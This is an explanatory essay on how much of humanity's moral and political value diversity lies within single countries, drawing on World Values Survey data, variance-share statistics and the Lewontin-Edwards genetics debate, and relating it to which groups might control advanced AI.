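# How Much of Humanity's Value Diversity Lies Within Single Countries, and What This Means for Who Controls Advanced AI

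## The question and the survey data behind it

Value diversity is the range of moral, religious and political views that people hold. Since the early 1980s, survey researchers have measured it by asking national samples in many countries the same questions. From the answers, researchers can work out how much of the variation lies between countries and how much lies within them. The split now matters in debates about who should control advanced artificial intelligence. If one government, or a few allied ones, controlled AI systems far more powerful than any others, the values of the people in charge could shape what happens to everyone else.

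Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how this could happen. Whoever first builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) must decide which principles it follows, and by default the project's governing board has the final say. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence soon after, the project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, or disarm other militaries without bloodshed. A private company would be less likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over. Rival states could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chip-making, but those threats would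 be weaker against an alliance that contains the whole chip supply chain. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative. They depend on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and the note also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors catch up.

If it did happen, the power holders, meaning the people whose values in fact guide how the most powerful AI systems are used, might be a president and a few advisers, a legislature, or (through elections) an electorate of hundreds of millions. Even the largest of these groups would leave out most of humanity. The United States, for instance, has about 4% of the world's population.

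One reply is that this exclusion matters less than it seems to, because people differ enormously inside every country. Any large nation has devout believers and atheists, socialists and free-marketeers, and people who think abortion is murder and people who think it is a right. Perhaps a single country already contains most of humanity's range of values, and adding other countries would bring in many more people but few new outlooks. Forethought makes a related claim in passing, that widening control from a coalition of democracies to all countries would add little moral diversity compared with widening it from one ruler to such a coalition.

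### What it means for a country to "hold" humanity's values

The claim that a population "holds" a view can mean at least three things. It can be about *presence*, meaning that at least some members have the view. It can be about *proportion*, meaning how common the view is in that population compared with the world. Or it can be about the *collective outcome*, meaning what the population would decide by voting, bargaining or delegation, given its members' views.

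These can differ. Suppose 55% of a town's residents would allow dogs in shared gardens and 45% would forbid them, and a block of twenty households in the town votes on the matter.

- If nineteen households favour dogs and one objects, both views are present and the block decides as the town would, although its proportions are badly off.
- If nine favour dogs and eleven object, the proportions are much closer to the town's (45% in favour instead of 55%), and yet the block decides the opposite way.
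- If eleven favour dogs and nine object, the block is a perfect miniature of the town. It will still keep dogs out if its rules require a two-thirds majority.

In a country of 300 million people, almost any view with a serious following somewhere on Earth will have some adherents. But the lone objector in the first block can speak at the meeting and still have no effect on the vote. Similarly, a country could contain every human outlook and still govern in a way that most of humanity would reject.

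Surveys measure proportion fairly directly. They are weaker evidence of whether a view is present at all, since a modest sample misses rare views. They cannot settle claims about collective outcomes, because those outcomes depend on institutions as well as opinions.

### The World Values Survey

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which repeatedly gives national samples a common questionnaire. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study (EVS). *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the WVS has surveyed over 450,000 people in 120 countries since then. A non-profit association coordinates the survey and provides the data for free.

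In its call for researchers to join the current wave, the World Values Survey (2025) asks each national team to raise its own fieldwork money and offers early access to the data in return. A country therefore enters the survey when somebody there, or somebody interested in it, finds the funds. This means the countries surveyed are not a random sample, and rich, stable countries with established survey firms can join more easily.

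Each national survey aims to represent adults who live in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The documentation of the seventh wave by the World Values Survey sets a minimum effective sample of 1,000 people in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and 1,200 in larger ones. Very large and diverse countries, such as China and the United States, must reach 1,500. (The effective sample is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The actual number of interviews is usually higher, because interviewers work through clusters of neighbouring households whose answers resemble one another.)

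Samples of this size are large enough to estimate how many people in a country accept divorce, but they can easily miss rare views. If one person in a thousand holds a view, a random sample of 1,200 has about a 30% chance of including nobody who holds it. If one in ten thousand holds it, that chance rises to about 89%, even though a country of 300 million would have 30,000 such people. A view's absence from a national sample is therefore poor evidence that nobody in the country holds it.

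Most of the questions have a fixed set of answers. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset*, by Gedeshi, Pachulia and colleagues, lists the topics that the two surveys share. In one long battery, respondents rate acts such as divorce, abortion, euthanasia, homosexuality, tax cheating, bribery and political violence on a ten-point scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Other questions cover how important God is in the respondent's life, how immigrants affect the country's development, whether incomes should be more equal, and whether rule by a strong leader, experts, the army or elected representatives is a good way to govern. The seventh wave added material on moral principles, migration and global governance. The questionnaire also covers subjects other than values, such as health, income and people's own experience. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) removed these questions and kept 144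 when they used the survey to compare the answers of AI language models with national opinion in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*.

That seventh wave is labelled 2017–2022 and contains 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories. The EVS ran its own wave in 36 European countries at about the same time, and the two organisations merged the questions they had in common. The resulting *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, published by GESIS, the German institute that archives the European data, has 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories, ten of which took part in both surveys. The joint file covers more countries than the WVS file but has fewer variables, 231 compared with 613.

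A new wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was planned to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026, but only scattered national results have come out so far. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis published one set in its *World Values Survey* (2026), based on 1,200 people interviewed in March and April 2025, and said comparisons with other countries would follow as their results appeared. The World Values Survey's news up to June 2026 did not announce a pooled file for the new wave. The European Values Study is further behind. According to its *Survey 2026*, the first country began interviews in December 2025 and the others were due to follow through 2026. Comparisons across the full set of countries therefore still use interviews from 2017 to 2023, or earlier waves.

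### Who is missing from the data

The World Values Survey describes its coverage as nearly 95% of the world's population, while the Center for Political Studies puts it at almost 90% in *WVS World Values Survey*. Both figures overstate the reach of any single wave because they count every country that has taken part at least once since 1981, and no wave comes close to including them all.

The largest gap in the joint file is sub-Saharan Africa. More than a billion people live there, but the file has samples from only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. South Africa, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are absent. Outside the region, the file also lacks Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan, Algeria, Israel, Nepal, Sri Lanka and North Korea.

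India was missing too until the final update of April 2024, which the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* records. Any analysis that used an earlier release of wave 7 therefore leaves out the world's most populous country. The Indian interviews, which took place in June and July 2023, were all in Hindi, although hundreds of millions of Indians speak something else. The WVS allows this because it requires a questionnaire only in languages that at least 15% of a country's population speaks, and none of India's other languages reaches that threshold. The European survey's threshold is 5%. The Pakistani interviews were likewise all in Urdu and the Kenyan ones all in Swahili.

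Smaller exclusions occur within participating countries, and every country's survey leaves out children. WVS Indonesia describes the general standard as coverage of at least 95% of a country's people, which lets teams skip small regions for practical reasons. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* explains that the team left out Jeju Island, which has under 1% of the population. The association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* reports that the sample included migrants and temporary residents but excluded prisons, military settlements and hospitals.

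These gaps affect the results in different ways. Leaving out linguistic minorities, soldiers and prisoners probably makes each country look more uniform than it is. Leaving out whole countries could hide differences between nations, depending on how unusual the missing ones are.

Differences in survey method can also look like differences between cultures. Most respondents spoke to an interviewer in their own home, but Americans answered online or by telephone, Canadians online, and Australians and Japanese by post. People tend to admit unpopular opinions more readily when no interviewer is present, which may explain part of any gap between, for example, Japan and Egypt on homosexuality. In countries that punish dissent, fear can have a similar effect on answers about the army or a strong leader. The surveys also took place at different times. Bolivian fieldwork began in January 2017, more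 than six years before the Indian interviews, with the COVID-19 pandemic in between.

Analysts also have to choose whether to weight countries equally or by population. If every country counts equally, Andorra's roughly 80,000 people affect the result as much as China's 1.4 billion. The joint file supplies weights for both approaches. The choice matters a great deal for questions about proportion, because "how common a view is in the world" can mean its average share across countries or its share among all people.

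### The between-country share

Researchers usually summarise such data in a single number. The *between-country share* is the fraction of all variation in an answer that lies between country averages. What remains is the *within-country share*, the variation among people of the same country. The usual measure of the between-country share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

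Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Between-country variance measures how far country averages are from the overall average, and within-country variance measures how far individuals are from their own country's average.

An invented example of two countries with three inhabitants each shows the arithmetic. All six people rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10. The answers are 2, 5 and 8 in country A, and 4, 7 and 10 in country B.

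1. The average is 5 in A and 7 in B, and the overall average is 6.
2. Each country's average lies 1 point from the overall average. The between-country variance is (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1.
3. In each country, individuals lie 3, 0 and 3 points from their own average. The within-country variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.
4. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 6) = 1/7, or about 14%.

So 14% of the variation lies between the countries and 86% within them. B is more permissive on average, but the most permissive person in A (with an 8) accepts divorce more readily than two of B's three inhabitants.

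If the answers had been 1, 2 and 3 in A and 8, 9 and 10 in B, the between-country variance would be 12.25 and the within-country variance two-thirds, which gives an ICC of about 95%. You could then predict someone's view of divorce closely from their country.

The calculation treats the six people as the entire population. Real surveys use samples, so the ICC needs a correction, because the averages of two samples will differ a little even when the underlying populations are identical. With three people per country the correction is large, since chance alone could easily produce a 2-point gap between the averages of such scattered answers. The standard estimate of the ICC for the first data set would be zero. The correction is negligible with 1,200 people per country, so sampling noise matters little for ICCs computed from the WVS.

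An ICC applies only to the survey question and set of countries used to calculate it. Adding a few countries with extreme averages raises it even if nobody's opinion changes, and a dataset of only European democracies will usually give a lower figure than a global one. An ICC describes the spread of answers, so we need a separate argument to establish how far it bears on the presence of views, their proportions or collective outcomes.

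### Personal values and attitudes

In this literature, "values" can refer to two things. *Personal values* are broad goals that people rate as guiding their lives, such as security, freedom or tradition. *Moral and political attitudes* are judgments on specific matters, such as divorce, religion, immigration or rule by a strong leader. Most of the WVS questions used to compare countries are about attitudes, but some are closer to personal values, such as one asking whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life.

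Values and attitudes are only loosely linked. Two people may both rank security among their highest values, yet one may welcome government cameras in public places (which the joint questionnaire asks about) while the other sees state surveillance as the main threat to her safety. People with different values can also share an attitude. A devout Catholic may oppose the death penalty because life is sacred, and a secular lawyer because courts make mistakes.

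Attitudes also attach to particular laws, churches and events, which differ from country to country and can change within a few years. In Greece, diaNEOsis found that approval of a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections rose by 8.7 percentage points between 2017 and 2025, to 17.7%. Some of that rise may come from a change in method, since the 2017 interviews were all face to face and some of the 2025 ones were online. Goals such as security or freedom are more abstract, and people almost anywhere can endorse them while disagreeing about what they require. There is no reason to expect the share of variation that lies between countries to be the same for both kinds of question, so a low share for personal values would not show that countries agree about abortion or military rule.

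## What a variance share implies, worked through

It is hard to tell from a between-country share of 10% alone how many people in a country hold a view, or which side would win a vote there, and the figure can sound as if countries hardly matter. Working out those results takes a model of how answers spread, and the simplest one uses bell curves.

Suppose people's positions on some question follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across humanity, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Country averages form a narrower bell curve around 0, whose variance is the between-country share. Positions within each country form another bell curve around the national average, whose variance is the within-country share. The square root of a variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far members of a group lie from its average.

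- With a 10% share, country averages have a standard deviation of 0.32 and compatriots one of 0.95.
- With a 30% share, the figures are 0.55 and 0.84.

The calculations below are illustrations, not findings about any actual country. Real survey answers are limited to a few fixed options and often cluster at one end of the scale.

### How much compatriots differ

The average squared gap between two randomly chosen people's positions is twice the variance of the group they come from. If the variance across all humans is set to 1, the average is 2 for two random humans. For two compatriots, it is 1.8 if differences between countries account for 10% of the variance and 1.4 if they account for 30%, or 90% and 70% of the figure for two random humans. Squaring exaggerates the contrast. After taking square roots, compatriots are only about 5% or 16% closer together than two random humans.

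A variance share can also be expressed as how often two random people from different countries are more alike than two random compatriots. If nationality made no difference, this would happen half the time. It happens 48% of the time when 10% of the variance lies between countries, and 44% of the time when 30% does. Knowing that two people are from the same country therefore tells you little about whether they agree on a single question.

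### Which side has the majority

Votes are far more sensitive. Suppose humanity splits evenly on a question, and one country's average lies one between-country standard deviation above the world's. Such a country is not unusual, since about one in six lies even further above. If 10% of the variance is between countries, this country's average is 0.32 above the world median. Its people have a standard deviation of 0.95, so the world median lies a third of a standard deviation below the national average, and about 63% of the population is above the world median. If the share is 30%, about 74% of the population is above it.

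The world is split evenly, but 74% of the country is on one side, which would be enough to win even under a two-thirds rule.

Most people in a country can also oppose a policy that most of humanity favours. Suppose 60% of humanity favours some policy. In a country one between-country standard deviation below the world average, support would be 47% if 10% of the variation lies between countries, and 36% if 30% does. About one in five countries would have a majority against the policy with a 10% share, and about one in three with a 30% share. If one of these countries controlled the most powerful AI systems and decided by majority vote, it would reject the policy despite humanity's support, even though most of the variation lies within countries.

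### Whether a rare view is present

Now suppose only people more than three standard deviations above the world average hold some extreme view. They make up 0.135% of humanity, or about one person in 740. In a country one between-country standard deviation below the average, the view is about 6 times rarer than in the world as a whole if 10% of the variance lies between countries, and about 120 times rarer if 30% does.

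Even so, a country of 330 million people would contain about 78,000 holders in the first case and 3,700 in the second. A country of five million would contain about 1,200 in the first case and 56 in the second. A survey of 1,200 people would probably miss them all, but a view can be heavily under-represented in a large population and still have thousands of holders.

This result depends more on the assumption of a normal distribution than the others do. The far tails of a real distribution can be much fatter or thinner than those of a normal one. Many rare views are also not extreme versions of common ones. For example, whether a country has any members of a small church may depend on where that church has sent missionaries.

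For some kinds of question, a low share does not even guarantee that two countries have any answer in common. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, compare countries with a statistic from population genetics called FST, treating each survey question as a gene and each answer as one of its variants. FST is a between-group share, which one can calculate from pairs of people:

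FST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

Here H_T is how often two people from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is how often two people from the same group do.

Suppose a question about religious denomination has ten possible answers, and countries A and B have equal populations. People in A are spread evenly over the first five answers, and people in B over the last five. Two people chosen at random from the same country give different answers 80% of the time, and two chosen from the combined population do so 90% of the time. FST is therefore (90 − 80) / 90, or 11%, even though nobody in A shares a denomination with anybody in B.

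Geneticists have run into an extreme version of this problem. In *Human Genetic Diversity and the Nonexistence of Biological Races*, Long and Kittles (2003) calculated an FST of 0.119 for eight human groups, which rose only to 0.183 when they added chimpanzees. They attribute this to hidden assumptions in the statistic. Yes-or-no questions do not have this weakness, because two countries that disagree completely on one have an FST of 100%. On a ten-point scale with roughly bell-shaped answers, a 10% share means heavy overlap. But for questions with many unordered answers, such as religion or party, it is safer to look at the answers themselves.

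### What more countries add

If several countries controlled AI jointly, their combined population would hold more of the world's variance than one country does. For a union of m equal-sized countries picked at random, the expected fraction is

1 − share / m

The formula follows from comparing pairs of people. Two random members of the union come from the same country with probability 1/m, in which case they differ less than two random humans by exactly the between-country share. Otherwise they differ as much as two random humans.

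| Countries in the union | Variance held, 10% share | Variance held, 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | 99% | 97% |

The second country adds as much diversity as all later ones combined. This somewhat supports the idea that widening control from a few countries to all of them adds little diversity, provided the few are chosen at random.

Allies tend to have similar histories, religions or levels of wealth, so together they usually hold less of the world's variance than the same number of random countries. Suppose the averages of ten allies have only half the variance that the averages of ten random countries would have. The alliance then holds 94.5% of the world's variance if 10% of that variance lies between countries, and 83.5% if 30% does. Both figures are slightly less than two random countries would hold. Two countries would hold all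 of the world's variance if their averages were one between-country standard deviation above and below the world average.

The fraction of the world's variance that a union lacks also equals the expected squared distance between its average and the world's, measured in world standard deviations. If the between-country share is 30%, a union of ten random countries lacks 3% of the variance, so its average typically lies about 0.17 standard deviations from the world's. On a question that divides humanity evenly, such a union would typically split 57 to 43. The ten similar allies lack 16.5%, and they would typically split about 67 to 33. Adding members does not bring a union's decisions closer to humanity's if the new members lean the same way as the old ones.

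### Lewontin and Edwards

So far each calculation has concerned a single question. A long argument in genetics shows what can change when there are many.

In *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, Lewontin (1972) used published data on 17 blood-group and blood-protein genes from populations around the world, which he sorted into seven races along mostly conventional lines. On average, 85.4% of the genetic diversity was within single populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. The share within populations ranged from 63.6% to 99.7%, depending on the gene. Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nothing justified its continued use.

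The main figure has held up well. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) reports that later studies, many of them using quite different genetic markers, put the within-population part at roughly 80–95%. Novembre also explains the figure in terms of message length. If you had to send a message stating which variant of a gene someone carries, knowing the person's population would shorten the message by 14.6% on average.

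Edwards (2003) gave the famous reply in *Human genetic diversity*. He accepted Lewontin's arithmetic but rejected the inference about classification. In his counterexample, a gene has two variants, "plus" and "minus". The plus variant is carried by 30% of people in the first population and 70% in the second.

1. For this gene, 84% of the variation lies within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure.
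2. Anyone who guesses a person's population from this one gene will be wrong 30% of the time.
3. Now take 100 such genes and count each person's plus variants. Members of the first population have 30 on average and members of the second 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 in both.
4. The two groups hardly overlap, so a guess based on the count is almost never wrong. Yet for each gene separately, 84% of the variation still lies within populations.

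Over 100 genes, chance differences between individuals mostly cancel out, while the small differences between the populations add up. Analyzing genes one at a time cannot detect this, however many genes are included.

Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much a racial label reveals about a typical gene, which is very little. Edwards asked whether many genes together reveal someone's population, and they do. Spielman and Smouse had already made Edwards's point in the 1970s, when they used several genes at once to match Amazonian people to their home villages more often than chance would.

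Witherspoon, Wooding and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic similarities within and between human populations*, found that they could classify people accurately with 100 variable sites in the genome, even though pairs from different populations were quite often more alike than pairs from the same one. Novembre puts the frequency of such cases at about 20% for 100 sites. It falls to practically zero with many thousands of sites.

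### Many survey questions at once

The arithmetic works for values too, although values and genes differ in other ways. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports that cultural FST between ethnolinguistic groups is about ten times as high as comparable genetic estimates.

If the share is 10% on every item, the typical gap between two countries' averages is the square root of twice the share, or 0.45 overall standard deviations. That equals 0.47 standard deviations within a country. Guessing which of the two countries a respondent comes from by choosing the one whose average is nearer to a single answer would be wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With k items that are independent within each country, the gap in within-country standard deviations is multiplied by the square root of k. With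 fifty items, it reaches 3.3 standard deviations, and the error falls to about 5%. If the share were 30%, the error would be 32% with one item and about one in two thousand with fifty.

A 10% share is a reasonable starting point for WVS data. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared all 1,770 pairs of 60 countries on 22 measures of values and attitudes from the sixth wave. On average, two countries differed by 0.39 standard deviations and their answers overlapped by 84%. With a 10% share, the model predicts 0.38 and 85%.

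*Machine Learning Culture* (Liew, Hamamura and Uchida, 2025) tested the guessing game on real respondents. Models trained on part of the sixth wave guessed which of two countries other respondents belonged to. Using ten questions about personal values, they were right 73% of the time for the United States and Japan, 75% for the United States and China, and 82% for Japan and China. Ten independent items, each with a 10% share, would give 77%.

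With up to 189 items, the models could tell Americans from the people of 59 other countries with an average accuracy of 95.5%. That is high, but 189 independent items would leave an error below one in a thousand. The real questions did about as well as 50 independent ones. Even this may overstate how well values distinguish the countries. In half of the comparisons, the most informative item was whether the respondent had signed a petition, which is a behavior rather than a value. Liew and colleagues also warn that flaws in the data can inflate accuracy. If one country's file has no answers to a question, a model can identify that country perfectly without learning anything about its culture.

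Real survey items do less well mainly because people's answers are correlated. Someone who condemns abortion will probably condemn divorce too, so the second answer adds little to the first. Survey answers are correlated within each country, whereas the genes in Edwards's example are correlated only when one pools the two populations.

Correlation between items can make the guess much less accurate. Suppose every pair of 50 items has a correlation of 0.2 within each country, and one country scores higher on all of them. Together they carry less information than five independent items, and the guess is wrong 31% of the time, compared with 5% if all 50 were independent. Adding hundreds more such items would barely help. Guesses from the WVS are more accurate than this because it covers many loosely related subjects, from religion to trust in parliament. Correlation can even make the guess more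 accurate, when two items are positively correlated within countries but one country scores higher on the first and lower on the second.

Single views are still present in any large country, as the earlier result showed, but Edwards's argument matters for whole outlooks, meaning combinations of views. Suppose ten independent questions each divide humanity evenly, and 10% of the variance on each lies between countries. In a country one between-country standard deviation above the world average on all ten, about 1% of people are above the world median on every question. In a country equally far below the average, about one person in 21,000 is. Each separate view is less than twice as common in the first country as in the second, but the full set is about 210 times as common. If the second country had 330 million people, about 16,000 of them would still hold the full set. The outlook would therefore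 be present there, but its share of the population would be much further from its share of humanity than is the case for any single view in it.

People's answers can identify their country even when compatriots are not much alike. On the 50 independent items that identify nationality with a 5% error, two random people from different countries are still more alike than two random compatriots about 36% of the time.

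### Errors in the answers

Survey respondents misread questions, tick the wrong box or make up an opinion on the spot. If such errors are random, they cancel out in an average over 1,200 respondents and hardly affect the variance between countries. But they make individuals look more different than they are, and the extra variation counts as within-country. A survey with careless respondents will therefore understate the between-country share.

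*Reliability* is the fraction of the observed variance that is not random error. If one knows it, the correction is simple:

corrected share = observed share / reliability

Suppose reliability is 0.7, so 30 of every 100 units of observed variance are error. Removing that error raises an observed between-country share of 10% to 10/70, or about 14%, and an observed share of 30% to 30/70, or about 43%. In a country one between-country standard deviation above the world average, the fraction of people above the world median then rises from 63% to 66% for the 10% share and from 74% to 81% for the 30% share.

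The reliability is hard to know. Hanel and colleagues built WVS scales from three to seven questions each and report reliabilities between 0.56 and 0.89. These are values of Cronbach's alpha, which treats answers to related questions as repeated measurements of the same thing. A single question is normally less reliable than a scale, because there are no other answers to average out a mistake. But alpha also counts anything specific to one question as error. If a woman accepts divorce but not abortion, the difference lowers alpha even though she means both answers. A correction for single questions based on alpha could therefore easily be too large.

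The formula also assumes that errors are random. If people in one country tend to avoid the ends of a scale, or a translation makes a question sound harsher, the error shifts the national average and inflates the between-country share. Dividing by reliability then inflates it further. Liew and colleagues reduced one such distortion in their ten value questions by measuring each answer against the respondent's own average.

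### India, Iceland and the weight of a country

India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so weighting countries equally rather than by population can greatly change the between-country share of variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Icelanders rate how justifiable divorce is at 8 on average, Indians rate it at 4, and the variance within each country is 6.

- If each country counts as one unit, the overall average is 6 and both countries lie 2 points from it. The between-country variance is 4, and the share is 4/10, or 40%.
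- If each person counts equally, the overall average is almost exactly India's 4. Icelanders are too few to matter, and the share is below 0.1%.

Lewontin faced the same choice about how to weight the Japanese and the Yanomama of the Orinoco. He gave every population equal weight and pointed out that this raised the between-group share, because the small, isolated populations in his data were the most genetically unusual.

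With values it can go the other way, because a very large country may be the unusual one. If nine countries of 10 million people average 6 and one of 90 million averages 3, again with a variance of 6 within each, the between-country share is 12% when countries count equally and 27% when people do. Weighting by population is the natural choice for claims about humanity, such as how common a view is in the world. There may be good reason to weight countries equally when analyzing how national cultures differ.

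Neither method removes the effect of where borders lie. Europe has about half as many people as India but dozens of countries, so differences between Portuguese and Finns count as between-country variation, while differences between Punjabis and Tamils count as within-country variation. If every Indian state became independent, the between-country share would probably rise even if nobody's values changed. Lewontin made a similar point about genetics, noting that the between-race share would be largest if every population counted as its own race. A low between-country share today is therefore partly due to a few very large countries.

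## Surveys of personal values

Psychologists who study personal values ask people what they want from life in general, without mentioning any particular law, church or party. Nationality usually accounts for about a fifth or less of the variation in their answers. These surveys are therefore the main evidence for the idea that one large country contains most of humanity's values.

Much of this research follows Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1992 he sorted values into ten types according to the motives they express:

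- self-direction, such as freedom and creativity
- stimulation, such as daring and a varied life
- hedonism, such as pleasure
- achievement, such as success and ambition
- power, such as wealth and authority over others
- security, such as the safety of one's family
- conformity, such as obedience and self-discipline
- tradition, such as respect for inherited customs
- benevolence, such as honesty, loyalty and helpfulness
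- universalism, such as equality, social justice and protecting the environment

*Human values and value instantiations* (Hanel, 2016) reviews the evidence for this scheme. In samples from more than 80 countries, people who care about one type of value also tend to care more about types with similar motives and less about types with opposing ones. Someone who longs for adventure, for example, usually puts less weight on security. The average order of importance is also similar across countries. In 56 countries, benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest.

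Individuals can disagree a lot about values even when countries share the same average ranking, so a shared ranking does not show how much of that disagreement lies between countries.

### How much nationality explains

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets, each with a different way of measuring values.

1. In 67 countries, 41,968 students and teachers completed the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate several dozen values, such as wisdom or obedience, as guiding principles in their lives.
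2. In 19 European countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes imaginary people, such as one who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and asks respondents how similar they are to each.
3. In 62 countries, 84,887 people in the representative samples of the World Values Survey (WVS) rated a shorter set of portraits.

According to Hanel, country explained on average between 2% and 12% of the differences between individuals in these data. Under the previous section's bell-curve model, if the share is 2%, a country one between-country standard deviation above the world average would have 56% of its people above the world median. With a 12% share, the figure would be 64%. At 2%, therefore, most countries would split almost evenly around the world median.

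Fischer and Schwartz concluded that there is more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter, and that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values linked to autonomy, close relationships and competence were important everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Schwartz later argued that a society's culture is external to its individual members. If so, a low share of variation between countries does not show that culture is weak.

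That agreement limits what we can infer about diversity from the low shares. If nearly everyone thinks helpfulness is important, a single country, or even a single village, will contain almost the full range of opinion about it. People who controlled very powerful AI systems would be more likely to disagree about whom to help, and at whose expense, than about whether helpfulness is good.

Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity showed signs of being part of a shared national culture, meaning that people within a country largely agree about it while countries differ. Conformity also bears more directly on government than most of the other value types, because it includes how much people value obedience. A country could be close to the world average on adventure and pleasure but far from it on deference to authority.

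### Work values and occupation

Management researchers have mostly used a different scheme, from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He derived it from surveys of employees at one multinational technology company and published it in 1980. It has four dimensions:

- *power distance*, how far people accept that power is unequal
- *individualism*, how far they act as individuals and not as members of a group
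- *masculinity*, how far they put competition and success above care and quality of life
- *uncertainty avoidance*, how nervous unclear or unpredictable situations make them

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that measured these dimensions in 32 countries and regions. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries, and about 80% lay within them.

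The 80% describes differences between sample averages, not between individual people. Each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, and averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. For example, if country averages have a variance of 4 and the averages of samples from the same country have a variance of 16, nationality accounts for 20% of the variance between sample averages. If the people within each sample also differ with a variance of 80, nationality accounts for only 4% of the variance between individuals.

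Earlier figures for individuals are about that low. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own estimate that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in his employees' answers, and a later reanalysis that put the figure at 1–7% for the questions behind his dimensions. But *Differences in work values* (2014), which also used data on individuals, found about 85% of the variation within countries and 15% between them. Part of the difference may come from the samples, because employees of one multinational have gone through similar hiring and training and probably resemble one another across borders more than whole populations do.

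Taras and colleagues also tested whether other groupings fit the data better than nationality, and occupation was the strongest candidate. They sorted the samples into seven occupational groups, from workers and clerks to top managers and students. These groups accounted for about half the variance in power distance, more than country did. Occupation also did better than country on individualism. On masculinity, it accounted for 12.8% of the variance and country for 18.5%, though there were many more countries than occupational groups. Age and gender accounted for almost none of the variance. A clustering algorithm divided the samples into four classes on individualism, which followed personal and national wealth, with richer people more individualistic. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker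 a few blocks away.

If the findings about occupation are right, a single country with a full range of jobs and incomes would contain much of the world's variation in work values. But the individualism classes depended on national wealth as well as personal wealth. Poor citizens of a rich country did not grow up in a poor society, so a single country would probably lack some of the world's variation in individualism.

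The comparison also has a more technical problem. Several of the groupings that explained more than nationality did were characteristics of countries, including corruption, long-term unemployment and economic freedom. Economic freedom accounted for nearly half the variance in power distance. A characteristic that all samples from a country share could hardly explain more than the country itself does, unless it changes over time or the analysis merges different countries. Both happened here, because Taras and colleagues matched each sample with national figures from its own period and, since data were scarce, treated the Arab countries as one unit and most of Africa as another. Some of their "within-country" variation is therefore variation between decades or between neighbouring states, which does not add to the diversity a single country has at any one time.

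### Personality as a yardstick

No fixed threshold separates a small share of variance from a large one, so *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compares values with personality, which few people think of as a product of national culture. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group explained 7–17% of the variance in personal values and 3–12% in personality traits. The shares for values were not statistically significantly larger than those for personality.

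Languages are an imperfect stand-in for countries. Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico fall into one group, which hides differences between the two countries. But each group answered its own translation of the questionnaire, and differences in wording can look like differences in values.

*Personality traits across countries* reports even smaller national differences in personality. Across more than 130,000 people in 23 countries, nationality explained an average of 1.8% of the variance in 30 narrow traits, such as anxiety, anger and modesty. Overall, sex explained more than nationality. Only liberalism reached 5%, the researchers' limit for calling countries similar. In personality tests, liberalism means a readiness to challenge authority and convention, and it is the trait closest to a political attitude.

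### How much two countries overlap

Variance shares are hard to picture, so Hanel and colleagues, whose comparison of 60 countries gave the previous section its average overlap of 84%, express similarity as the percentage of responses that two groups have in common. Imagine the bell curves of two countries' answers drawn on top of each other. The overlap is the area that lies under both. If the averages differ by d standard deviations and the curves have the same width,

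overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average. A gap of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%, a gap of 0.5 gives 80%, and a gap of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, still gives 69%. Hanel and colleagues checked the results against a version that does not assume bell curves, and the two differed by only about 2 percentage points on average.

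Ten of the 22 variables were Schwartz's value types. The other twelve were attitudes, such as trust in strangers, political position and views on whether various acts are justifiable.

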